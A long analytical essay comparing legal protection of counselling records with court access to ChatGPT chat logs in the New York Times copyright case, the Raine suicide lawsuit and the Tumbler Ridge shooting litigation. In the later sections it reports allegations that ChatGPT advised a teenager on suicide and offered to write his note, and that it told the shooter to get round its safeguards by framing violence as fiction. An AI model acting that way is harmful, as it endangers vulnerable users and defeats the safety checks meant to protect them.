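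In 2012 a trial judge in the state called the provisions practically unworkable and potentially incompatible with a proper defence, according to another LEAP summary. Survivors and their advocates think the law protects too little. *NSW's review into victim-survivors' counselling records leaves the machinery of intrusion intact*, an opinion piece in Zee Feed, describes a woman whose call to a support line was read aloud in court in front of the man who had harmed her. In AAP's *Calls to keep sex assault counselling notes under wraps*, union leader Mark Morey said that many services hand over notes because fighting the request costs too much. If he is right, some records reach the defence without any judge properly applying the three-part test.

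In July 2026 the state government commissioned independent research into the privilege. The New England Times (2026) reported that the researchers would consider absolute privilege as an alternative.

### England and Wales: the police ask first

In England and Wales, the police may want a complainant's counselling notes before prosecutors have charged anyone. They must follow reasonable lines of enquiry, whether these point towards or away from a suspect. If they obtain notes that could help the defence, the prosecutor generally has to disclose them. The defence can also ask a court to summon the record holder under a 1965 Act. The legal scholar Jennifer Temkin questioned whether this procedure protected complainants well enough.

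Under the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024, police in England may ask for counselling notes only if the notes are likely to have substantial probative value for a reasonable line of enquiry. New South Wales uses almost the same phrase, but a judge applies it and can read the notes first. An English officer has to predict what the notes contain, and if the prediction is wrong, the police will have read notes that don't help the investigation.

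In July 2025 the Law Commission, which can only recommend changes to the law, called for stricter controls on complainants' personal records and for independent legal advice when someone requests them. The Irish Examiner's *The counselling room is not a court room* describes a 2026 Irish government bill that would create a presumption against disclosing counselling notes in sexual offence trials.

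### Does fear of disclosure keep people away?

The case for a strong privilege depends on how patients behave. In *Jaffee*, Scalia asked how many people avoid therapy, or hold things back, because they fear disclosure in court and, separately, how many of them would change their minds if they had a privilege. The majority referred to studies cited by associations of psychiatrists and psychologists but didn't discuss their findings.

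The Canadian ombudsperson's survey of survivors helps answer Scalia's first question but not the second. The Wisconsin majority relied mostly on *Jaffee* and other courts' opinions, and gave no figures for people who had avoided therapy under the old rule. Karofsky cited an estimate that about 36% of sexual assaults are reported to police. The reasons she listed for not reporting were shame, fear of retribution and fear of not being believed, so the low reporting rate is poor evidence about the effect of therapy-record rules.

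New South Wales has had its privilege for almost 30 years, but its government is only now commissioning research on how disclosure affects survivors' decisions to seek support, according to Shepparton News. A useful study could compare changes in the use of counselling in Wisconsin after 2023 with changes in states that kept private review. It might find little difference, though, if few patients had heard of the ruling. The existing evidence makes it likely that the risk of disclosure keeps some survivors from seeking counselling, but it doesn't show how many more would seek it under a near-absolute privilege.

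### Certainty against lost evidence

| Where | Who may read the notes first | What someone must show for that |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, therapeutic records | The judge | The notes contain evidence that could raise a reasonable doubt, and production is necessary in the interests of justice |
| US, child abuse agency's file | The judge | A plausible basis for thinking the file contains material evidence |
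| US federal courts, therapy notes in civil cases | Nobody, unless the patient waives the privilege or an exception applies | The need for the evidence is not enough |
| Wisconsin, private therapist's notes | Nobody, unless the patient agrees or a narrow exception applies | The need for the evidence is not enough |
| New South Wales, trial | The judge | No fixed test before the judge reads them |
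| England and Wales, police request | The police | The notes are likely to have substantial probative value |

In the earlier example, the accused man learns from a friend of the complainant that she told her psychologist a different man attacked her. In Wisconsin, he could try to use the friend's evidence, but no judge could read a private psychologist's notes without the complainant's agreement, however reliable the friend was. In New South Wales, a judge could read the notes straight away and would then have to decide whether the friend's evidence was an adequate substitute. In England, the police could request the notes, and the accused would depend on an officer and then a prosecutor to recognise that they helped him.

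The Wisconsin rule gives complainants the clearest assurance of confidentiality, but it withholds the notes even when there is good reason to think they would clear the defendant. That is a much more serious loss than in *Jaffee*, where the family lost evidence for a damages claim and there were other witnesses to the shooting. Since nobody knows how many more people would seek therapy under a near-absolute privilege, the argument for private review seems stronger in criminal cases. A privilege for conversations with AI would involve the same trade-off.

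A balancing system can still give patients some certainty. New South Wales bars counselling records from preliminary proceedings altogether, which disadvantages the defence relatively little because it can apply again for the trial. A counsellor there can promise a client that nobody can use the notes at a bail hearing, but not that the defence will never see them.

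## Twenty million ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case

Two federal judges in New York had to decide whether publishers suing OpenAI could examine 20 million ChatGPT conversations, almost all from users with no part in the case. A judge deciding whether to open a counselling file usually has to consider only one patient.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other publishers, including the Daily News and Ziff Davis, brought similar cases, which the same court now handles together. The publishers, called the News Plaintiffs in court papers, allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats the articles to users. OpenAI relies mainly on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. The publishers want the conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, while OpenAI wants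 to show that people mostly use it for other things.

Like auditors, the publishers suing OpenAI need to know what a chatbot told a large number of strangers. They are looking for copied text rather than harm to users, though, and unlike most auditors they can ask a judge to make OpenAI cooperate.

### Chats that users had deleted

The publishers first worried that the evidence would disappear. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, refused to make OpenAI keep all its chat logs. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still had not told her whether it would set those chats aside without an order. Wang (2025), in *Order*, then directed it to keep every log it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

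Courts have good reason to stop a record holder from destroying evidence, as the crisis centre in *Carosella* did. The order did not allow anyone outside OpenAI to read the chats. But it overrode users' decisions to delete their chats, and a preserved chat can leak or become the subject of a later order.

Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That may be true, but other users delete chats because the contents are private, and the order covered everyone's chats.

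The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which both sides agreed to in October, ended OpenAI's continuing duty to keep deleted chats, with some exceptions. The sample that the publishers eventually received left out deleted and temporary chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and it stopped at November 2024, so it included none of the deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep from May 2025.

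### From 1.4 billion to 20 million

OpenAI compresses old conversations before storing them. It said it would have to decompress billions of them to find every chat that mentions the New York Times, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, and OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The publishers asked the court for 120 million in July but then accepted 20 million, reserving the right to ask for more. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample is random, covers December 2022 to November 2024, and excludes chats from business and education customers.

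The publishers had reason to want a large sample, because they estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations would relate to their work. That is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million, or 1,200 to 7,200 in a sample of 120 million.

OpenAI then said it had offered a pool of conversations to search, while the publishers said it had promised to hand over the whole pool. In October the publishers asked Wang to order the full handover, and she did so on 7 November. On 3 December she refused to reconsider, and the next day she told OpenAI to give the same conversations to a group of authors suing over their books.

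Wang was sceptical, and asked why OpenAI had spent time and money removing identifying details from all 20 million conversations if it had never intended to hand them all over. OpenAI replied that it always does this before analysing what chats contain, and cited its own study of a million messages, which its researchers were not allowed to read.

### OpenAI's case for searching first

In a brief asking Stein to overturn the orders, OpenAI (2025) proposed searching the 20 million conversations for the publishers' work, using keywords and software that finds matching runs of words, and handing over the matches in confidence. Automated classifiers would sort the rest by type of use, so that both sides could count each type without reading the conversations.

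By the publishers' estimate, this would keep at least 99.994% of the conversations from them. But the News Plaintiffs (2025) denied conceding that those conversations were irrelevant. They cited OpenAI's research, which suggested that 14 to 24% of users look for information about people, current events, products and recipes. Publishers cover the same subjects, so they may lose these users as readers even when ChatGPT copies nothing. OpenAI (2025) replied that, even on this argument, up to 86% of the conversations were irrelevant.

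OpenAI also argued that de-identification would leave much of the private content in place. Its process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove medical details, finances or immigration status. As an example of re-identification, OpenAI pointed to AOL, an internet company that in 2006 published the searches of 650,000 users without their names. Two Times reporters identified one of them.

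The AOL example is only partly comparable, because AOL released the searches to the public, while the ChatGPT sample would go to lawyers and experts who had promised confidentiality. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Law that he couldn't imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone (*OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, 2025). His point addresses the worry about being identified more than the worry about being read, since a user may not want a stranger to read about their illness even if the stranger will never know who they are.

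OpenAI added that the users had no stake in the lawsuit and no chance to object. It relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeal decision about thousands of wiretapped phone calls that the American financial regulator wanted from the defendants. The court held that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to the relevant calls. It found that a protective order was not enough, because the regulator would still hear irrelevant and possibly very personal conversations.

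In an earlier objection, OpenAI (2025) had also cited a 2021 case about Noom, a company with an automated weight-loss coach. In that case, a judge of the same New York court made the plaintiffs use search terms instead of giving them every chat from about 2,500 users. OpenAI pointed out that 20 million conversations is 8,000 times that number of users.

### Why the judges ordered the whole sample

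Wang considered all 20 million conversations relevant. Those that reproduced the publishers' articles mattered to the publishers' claims, and the others mattered to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. OpenAI had made the unrelated conversations relevant by relying on them.

She called the users' privacy concerns sincere but thought three things protected the users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and the protective order. The reduction is the weakest protection because, although any particular chat probably has less than a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, it doesn't help the people whose chats are included.

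Wang also relied on *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California copyright case brought by music publishers, where the court had ordered Anthropic to hand over an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered the sample, so the California judge never had to weigh users' privacy against the request. This is a good reason not to treat the case as a precedent on privacy. But OpenAI's lawyer had earlier told Wang that *Concord* was the "most pertinent and relevant" case on sampling chats. The publishers also noted that the same law firm represented both AI companies.

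Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He could overturn them only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law, so his ruling doesn't mean he would have chosen the same method. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

According to the legal blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein distinguished *Rajaratnam* because it involved secret recordings that may have been illegal. ChatGPT users had voluntarily given OpenAI their words, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. He also held that OpenAI had identified no authority requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome method or explain why she had rejected OpenAI's alternative.

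Voluntary sharing is a weak reason to discount privacy, since patients also talk to their therapists voluntarily. But Stein found only that the users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded.

The argument about relevance is stronger. *Rajaratnam* protected irrelevant conversations, and Wang found that none of these were irrelevant. But a conversation about a recipe might matter only as an example of ordinary use, and counting such conversations could then be enough. Wang accepted this reasoning elsewhere in the same litigation. For logs from OpenAI's API, which businesses use to build its models into their own products, she told the parties to use classifiers and other information that did not reveal the content. Consumers had at least as strong a claim to that protection as those businesses.

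### What OpenAI handed over

OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025, while Stein was still considering its objection. It had blacked out passages with an AI tool, which made more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data "unusable".

A version with fewer redactions followed on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The News Plaintiffs (2026) complained that even this version hid some of their own names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles. They had first asked for chat logs in May 2024 and waited about 20 months for a usable copy.

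In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) that the two sides were to discuss privacy safeguards at a confidential settlement conference. The users could not attend or find out what the two sides said about protecting them.

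The publishers asked the court in July to punish OpenAI. They allege that by June 2023 OpenAI had collected 78 million de-identified conversations for an internal project on copied text and had tools to search them. Yet in 2025 OpenAI told the court that it would have to design a custom system to search a large set of logs.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after Wang's preservation order. More than a million of the conversations chosen for the sample were gone by the time OpenAI prepared it, and a processing error affected another 731,402. OpenAI replaced all of these with other conversations. The publishers argue that this left too few chats in which ChatGPT had looked up their articles online, and they want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

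In May 2026, after months of resisting the request for the 78 million conversations, OpenAI told the publishers that the data had been available since April 2025 on a computer they could inspect. If so, the publishers already had access to all 78 million while OpenAI was arguing that 20 million were too private to hand over, which makes its privacy argument look less consistent.

These accusations come from one side's motion. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion as of early December 2026.

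OpenAI has since used the conversations in its defence. In September both sides asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reported that OpenAI had counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, far below the publishers' estimate of 200 to 1,200. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because a chat can relate to an article without repeating it word for word. The publishers also dispute that the sample is representative.

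An auditor would probably face some of the same difficulties. The publishers depended on OpenAI to tell them which conversations existed, whether anyone could search them and which ones it had deleted. They eventually got better answers by questioning an OpenAI employee under oath twice. An auditor without a court's powers might have had to accept the first answers.

### The Canadian steps at this scale

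| Step | Canadian records regime | The New York orders |
|---|---|---|
| Specific grounds | The accused explains why a particular record meets the threshold | The whole random sample counted as relevant |
| Notice | The accused serves the complainant and the record holder | No individual notice to users |
| Standing | The complainant can appear, with a lawyer | OpenAI raised users' privacy for them |
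| Private review | The judge reads the record before deciding whether to release it | No judge read the conversations first |
| Conditions | The judge can have passages removed and restrict copying | De-identification, a protective order and limits on copying |

The New York court's procedure was most like Canada's in the conditions it placed on access. Under the protective order, only the publishers' lawyers and experts could see the conversations, and they could not disclose them without permission or use them commercially. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes further controls meant to stop the publishers copying or printing anything not directly relevant. These users had more protection than a Canadian complainant in one respect, because the publishers' experts would normally not know whose chat they were reading, while a complainant's therapy notes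 may go to a man who knows her.

However, a Canadian judge decides which passages to remove, whereas in the New York case the defendant decided, and its tool removed evidence that the other side needed. A neutral expert could remove the identifying details instead, under written rules that both sides had seen. This would work as well for 20 million conversations as for 20, since software would remove most of the details in either case.

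Nobody could give specific grounds for each conversation in a random sample, because the conversations are not chosen for their content. The publishers could still have been required to explain why they needed the text of unrelated chats and not just a count of them. A Canadian judge must also give reasons for ordering production. If Wang had been required to explain why OpenAI's search would not be enough, she would have needed a few pages, however many conversations were in the sample.

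Private review by a judge is the step that clearly fails at this scale. At one minute per conversation, one person working full time would need about 167 years to read 20 million. But a search could first narrow down the conversations to review. If it found 1,200 matches, a court-appointed expert could read them in 100 hours, at five minutes each, and then advise the judge on what to release.

A search can miss matches, and the publishers had little reason to trust one that OpenAI ran. The expert could run the search instead and read some of the conversations it rejected, but would have to read many because matches are so rare. If the expert read 10,000 rejected conversations and found no match, the search could still have missed up to about 6,000 in the full sample, at 95% confidence. A reasonable court might therefore decide that the publishers' experts should search everything themselves,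 in a secure system that shows them only the matches and a limited number of other conversations.

The search would also be harder to design in an audit for harm. The publishers could compare ChatGPT's replies with their own articles, but an auditor would have no equivalent text for identifying harmful replies. A chatbot can encourage suicide in words that would be harmless in another conversation, and an auditor who searched only for known phrases would miss such replies.

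OpenAI can message its users, so it could have notified those in the sample before it separated their chats from their accounts. But letting users withdraw their chats could distort the evidence. People who had used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be especially keen to withdraw, much as Stein supposed that some users delete chats to hide infringement. Canadian law avoids this problem by letting the complainant object to disclosure but not veto it. If even 1% of 20 million users objected, however, a court would have 200,000 objections to read, so it would need someone to represent all the objectors.

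In New York, OpenAI was in effect doing that job, although it had its own reasons to withhold the conversations. Each chat it withheld gave the publishers one less chance to find copied text, and under its proposal they would have depended on a search of OpenAI's data to find the rest. The publishers called the privacy argument a "pretext". Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law it was a reasonable public relations reaction but not a reasonable legal one. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the argument about private content left in the chats is a good one. But an advocate with no stake in the copyright claims could have made it more credibly and also asked why OpenAI kept so many conversations.

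A court could appoint one lawyer to represent all the users in the sample. This would cost little compared with the "millions of dollars" that OpenAI says it spent on producing evidence. The lawyer could argue for a smaller sample or better redactions without contacting each user. The Times had lawyers to argue against disclosing its own records. When OpenAI asked for logs of the newspaper's use of its models, the Times opposed the request, citing among other things the privilege that protects reporters' work, and Wang refused to order the newspaper to hand over the logs.

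## Users as victims and as suspects: the ChatGPT harm lawsuits and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The ChatGPT users in the New York sample were bystanders in a dispute about newspaper articles, but other lawsuits are about what happened to a user or what a user did. Parents in California say ChatGPT helped their son kill himself, and families in British Columbia say OpenAI should have warned police about a user who later attacked a school. Both cases depend on chats, but the reasons for keeping those chats private differ because the user is the alleged victim in one case and the attacker in the other.

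### Adam Raine's chats as defence evidence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had advised him on how to do it. They relied partly on OpenAI's records. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that these included 377 messages that the company's systems had flagged for self-harm.

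OpenAI used the same conversations in its formal answer in November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it argued that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. He had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI also cited a medication that could make suicidal thoughts worse.

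According to Gizmodo, OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without his parents' permission, using it for self-harm and getting around its safety measures. OpenAI was using a teenager's private messages to present him as partly responsible for what happened.

The figure of 100 is hard to interpret without the rest of the conversations, which would show whether ChatGPT refused to discuss suicide methods after giving a crisis line's number or kept discussing them. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that in Adam's last hours ChatGPT gave him a pep talk and offered to write a suicide note, and that OpenAI had no explanation for those hours.

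Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but he had told ChatGPT about them, which suggests that OpenAI had some warning.

OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's complaint had quoted only selected parts of the chats, so the company had given the court the transcripts under seal and limited the sensitive evidence it cited in public. By 17 December, the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

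### Should OpenAI have needed a judge's permission?

The rules upheld in *J.J.* require a Canadian accused who already has a complainant's private record to ask a judge before using it. Those rules would not apply to OpenAI even in Canada, because it is a defendant in a civil case, and it could describe Adam's mental health in its answer without asking anyone first.

A judge applying a similar test would probably have admitted most of this evidence, because the cause of Adam's death is the main issue. But the judge could have considered beforehand whether the details of his medication had to appear in a public document. Once reporters had published those details, sealing the transcripts couldn't make them private again.

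There is also a good reason to treat the two situations differently. A complainant is a witness in the state's prosecution, whereas Adam's parents chose to sue and quoted his chats themselves. If OpenAI had needed permission to quote other parts of the chats, it might have had to wait months to answer a misleading selection.

In American civil courts, someone who sues over an injury generally has to let the other side see records related to it. California's privilege for therapy has an exception for cases where patients, or people suing over a patient's death, make the patient's mental condition an issue. In 1970, the state's Supreme Court limited this exception to the condition the lawsuit raises, so the other side can't search everything the patient ever told a therapist. The same limit would make sense for chats. Adam's conversations about suicide are plainly relevant to his parents' claim,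 but a conversation about a friend's family troubles might not be.

### The request about the memorial

OpenAI also wanted records it didn't already have. Harrison Dupré, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company asked the family for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with eulogies, photographs and videos. The family's lawyers called this "intentional harassment".

OpenAI may have had a legitimate purpose. If Adam did reach out to people he trusted, some of them probably attended his memorial and could say what he had told them. But an attendance list is a poor way to find them because it would also name distant relatives and classmates who barely knew him. OpenAI could have asked his parents whom he had confided in. Its request resembles a Canadian application for a therapy file based only on the file's existence.

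The argument about deterring complainants from reporting also has some force here. A parent deciding whether to sue a chatbot company may now expect its lawyers to contact everyone who came to their child's funeral. Nobody appears to have measured how many families this would discourage from suing.

### Other users' chats in the California cases

In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve lawsuits, including the Raine case, under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI supported the grouping, while Adam's father and another plaintiff, First County Bank, opposed it. The order paused the cases and barred new motions about evidence until a coordinating judge took over, although the parties still had to discuss requests they had already made. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according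 to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs argue that GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT, is a defective product. In their petition to group the cases, they blamed features that many other users also had, such as a memory that stored intimate details and a tendency to affirm whatever users felt. They expected to exchange terabytes of data. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reported ruling on whether the plaintiffs may see ChatGPT's conversations with people who haven't sued.

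The New York orders are an imperfect precedent for that request. A random sample suited a dispute about how people normally use ChatGPT, but most of it would be irrelevant in these cases. The plaintiffs would probably prefer conversations that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm. Those would include some of the most sensitive chats OpenAI holds, and would omit any that its systems missed.

The plaintiffs can first compare their own chats, which requires nobody else's consent. If ChatGPT responded in the same harmful way in several of the twelve cases, that would be evidence of a design fault. It wouldn't show how common the fault was, because people who weren't harmed rarely sue.

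### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to tell police. They had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. Van Rootselaar later used a second account. OpenAI found it only after her name became public, and then reported it to police.

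The letter doesn't mention any disagreement among staff. Six days earlier, Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) had summarised press reports, based on unnamed sources, that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and some had wanted to alert the authorities. If those reports are right, the public learned an important fact about the decision from insiders rather than from OpenAI's official explanation.

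O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence might not mention a target, a weapon and a time. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account banned in June. The change in criteria therefore seems enough to explain the different outcome, without any new information about the user.

The date of that change matters because, if the more flexible criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned and might have referred this one in time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and had not received an answer by the time of its report.

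Looser criteria also produce more false warnings. Suppose reviewers look at 100,000 users who have written something violent, and ten of them are planning an attack. If the reviewers recognise nine of the ten and wrongly refer only 2% of the others, police will receive nine real warnings and about 2,000 false ones. The people wrongly referred will include novelists and people who were frightened by their own thoughts and wanted help.

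### What governments and OpenAI changed

Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two days before the letter. In the letter, O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular checks of the thresholds that trigger automated alerts. O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would work with the government on its referral criteria and on being open about its reports to police. In March, Solomon said that chief executive Sam Altman had agreed to include Canadian experts in mental health and law in the office that assesses threats.

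Solomon had not been satisfied with the letter. According to *OpenAI vows safety policy changes after Tumbler Ridge shooting*, he said that OpenAI had given no detailed plan, and that Canadians deserved to know how reviewers make decisions, apply the thresholds and balance privacy against safety. The Logic reported that the federal government had threatened legislation and reconvened an expert panel on online harms. These responses are mostly promises and pressure, and none gives outsiders a right to examine OpenAI's decisions.

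Canada's privacy regulators were finishing a separate investigation of OpenAI, which they had opened in 2023. In May 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (Dufresne, 2026) announced that OpenAI had not respected Canadian privacy laws when it initially trained ChatGPT. OpenAI agreed to further protections. Canadian officials were thus asking the company to use less personal information in training and to share more of it with police. OpenAI can do both, but it can also cite whichever demand suits it.

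### The fight over publishing the shooter's chats

The public first read parts of the shooter's conversations in the American magazine Mother Jones in September 2026. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) says the article, which did not describe its sources, alleged that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the federal government said the article raised "serious questions" and that the journalist was still waiting for OpenAI's answers.

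Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting have sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims, and the British Columbia government has also sued. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' lawsuits so that courts in British Columbia could hear them, arguing that the witnesses and records were there. The police, school and medical records probably are in British Columbia, but the alerts, reviewers' notes and referral criteria belong to OpenAI, which has its headquarters in California.

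OpenAI and Altman also asked the court to seal the chat logs. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She held that OpenAI and Altman had not shown specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in open court files. Many of the conversations were already public through the press, which made a blanket request "particularly inappropriate". She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for conversations about making explosives and other weapons.

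OpenAI had relied on three outside interests, and Corley found problems with each:

- It cited British Columbia's privacy law, but only vaguely, and no person or organisation there had claimed a privacy interest. The provincial government opposed sealing.
- It cited the police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy.
- It cited the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

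The last finding leaves room for OpenAI to make a better argument under the same Act if the San Francisco plaintiffs ask for other users' chats. The first is less reassuring than it sounds, because the shooter's classmates or relatives may appear in the logs without knowing it, in which case they can't object to publication.

Corley also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She reasoned that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The shooter was responsible for the killings, but she may also have been a vulnerable young user to whom ChatGPT responded badly, so a rule that sorted users into victims and suspects would be hard to apply to her.

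### What an outside reviewer would need

The shooter's chats alone can't show whether OpenAI made a reasonable decision in June 2025. Anyone who reads them now knows what she did next, and remarks that seemed ambiguous then may look like obvious warnings. A fair reviewer would need to see how OpenAI treated similar users at the time.

| Material | What it could show | Does it contain users' private words? |
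|---|---|---|
| The old and new referral criteria, with dates | Whether staff followed the criteria, and when OpenAI changed them | No |
| Numbers of bans, human reviews and police referrals | How unusual the decision was | No |
| Alerts and staff notes about the account | What reviewers saw and why they disagreed | Probably some |
| The shooter's chats from both accounts | How clear the danger was and how ChatGPT replied | Yes |
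| A sample of other banned accounts | Whether staff treated similar users alike | Yes |

The first two rows would answer much of what Solomon asked, and users' privacy is no reason to withhold them. OpenAI could argue that publishing exact criteria would help dangerous users avoid detection, but it could still show the criteria to a reviewer in confidence.

The last row raises the hardest privacy problem because almost no one in the sample will have hurt anyone. A reviewer might read 200 anonymised accounts that OpenAI banned around the same time and decide which to refer before learning what OpenAI did. The sample could include the shooter's account, although a reviewer might recognise it after this month's release.

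OpenAI faces similar questions about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. If the case continues, the claim that it could not have known will depend on what the attacker wrote and what OpenAI's staff and systems detected.

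### Who may claim the user's privacy

Protections designed for complainants suit the Raine case fairly well. Adam confided in ChatGPT much as people confide in counsellors, and he is the person it allegedly harmed. His parents can choose which parts of his chats to keep sealed, as a complainant can choose to lift a publication ban. A judge could also refuse intrusive requests, such as the one about his memorial, without depriving OpenAI of evidence it needs.

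Those reasons don't apply to the Tumbler Ridge shooter, since sealing her chats would not encourage any victim to come forward. Secrecy might be justified in a similar case because a living suspect needs a fair trial, or because people with violent thoughts may stop asking for help if they expect a chatbot company to expose them. Neither reason supports sealing everything a dead attacker wrote, and the second concerns users in general more than her.

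A chat log contains both the user's confidences and the ChatGPT replies that the plaintiffs say caused harm. If OpenAI can seal the whole log to protect the user, it also hides the evidence against itself. Its concern for privacy may still be sincere, though two users have accused it of letting "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

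A court could therefore give little weight to a company's privacy objection unless the user, the family or an independent lawyer for the people in the log supports it. In Tumbler Ridge, such a lawyer could have searched the chats for the names of classmates and relatives, and asked Corley to remove them but leave ChatGPT's replies in place.

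## European rules that open sensitive data to auditors and researchers

The American judges who ruled on ChatGPT logs relied on general rules about evidence and open courts. The European Union has passed laws specifically for people who want to examine a technology company's data for signs of harm. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, lets a regulator order a large company to give researchers unpublished data. The AI Act lets developers use health data and other sensitive information to check their own systems for bias. Neither law requires the consent of the people in the data for these uses.

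### The ban both laws start from

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, including data about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, unless an exception applies. Processing includes storing and reading. A conversation in which someone tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts almost certainly contains health data, so an auditor in Europe needs an exception to read it.

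Explicit consent is one exception. The exceptions for processing for reasons of substantial public interest and for scientific research matter more here, because they don't depend on the user agreeing. Both need a basis in EU or national law, which must be proportionate and protect the people concerned.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* sets out the procedure for researchers' data requests under the DSA and treats the company's disclosure separately from the researchers' use. The company may hand over special-category data under the public interest exception because the law obliges it to. The researchers must show that they have their own legal grounds for using the data. Canadian law also treats obtaining a record and using it as separate acts.

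The GDPR normally requires researchers who get personal data from a company to tell the people concerned. They are exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, particularly in scientific research. In a study of thousands of conversations, most users would probably never learn that anyone had read theirs.

### How a researcher gets data under Article 40

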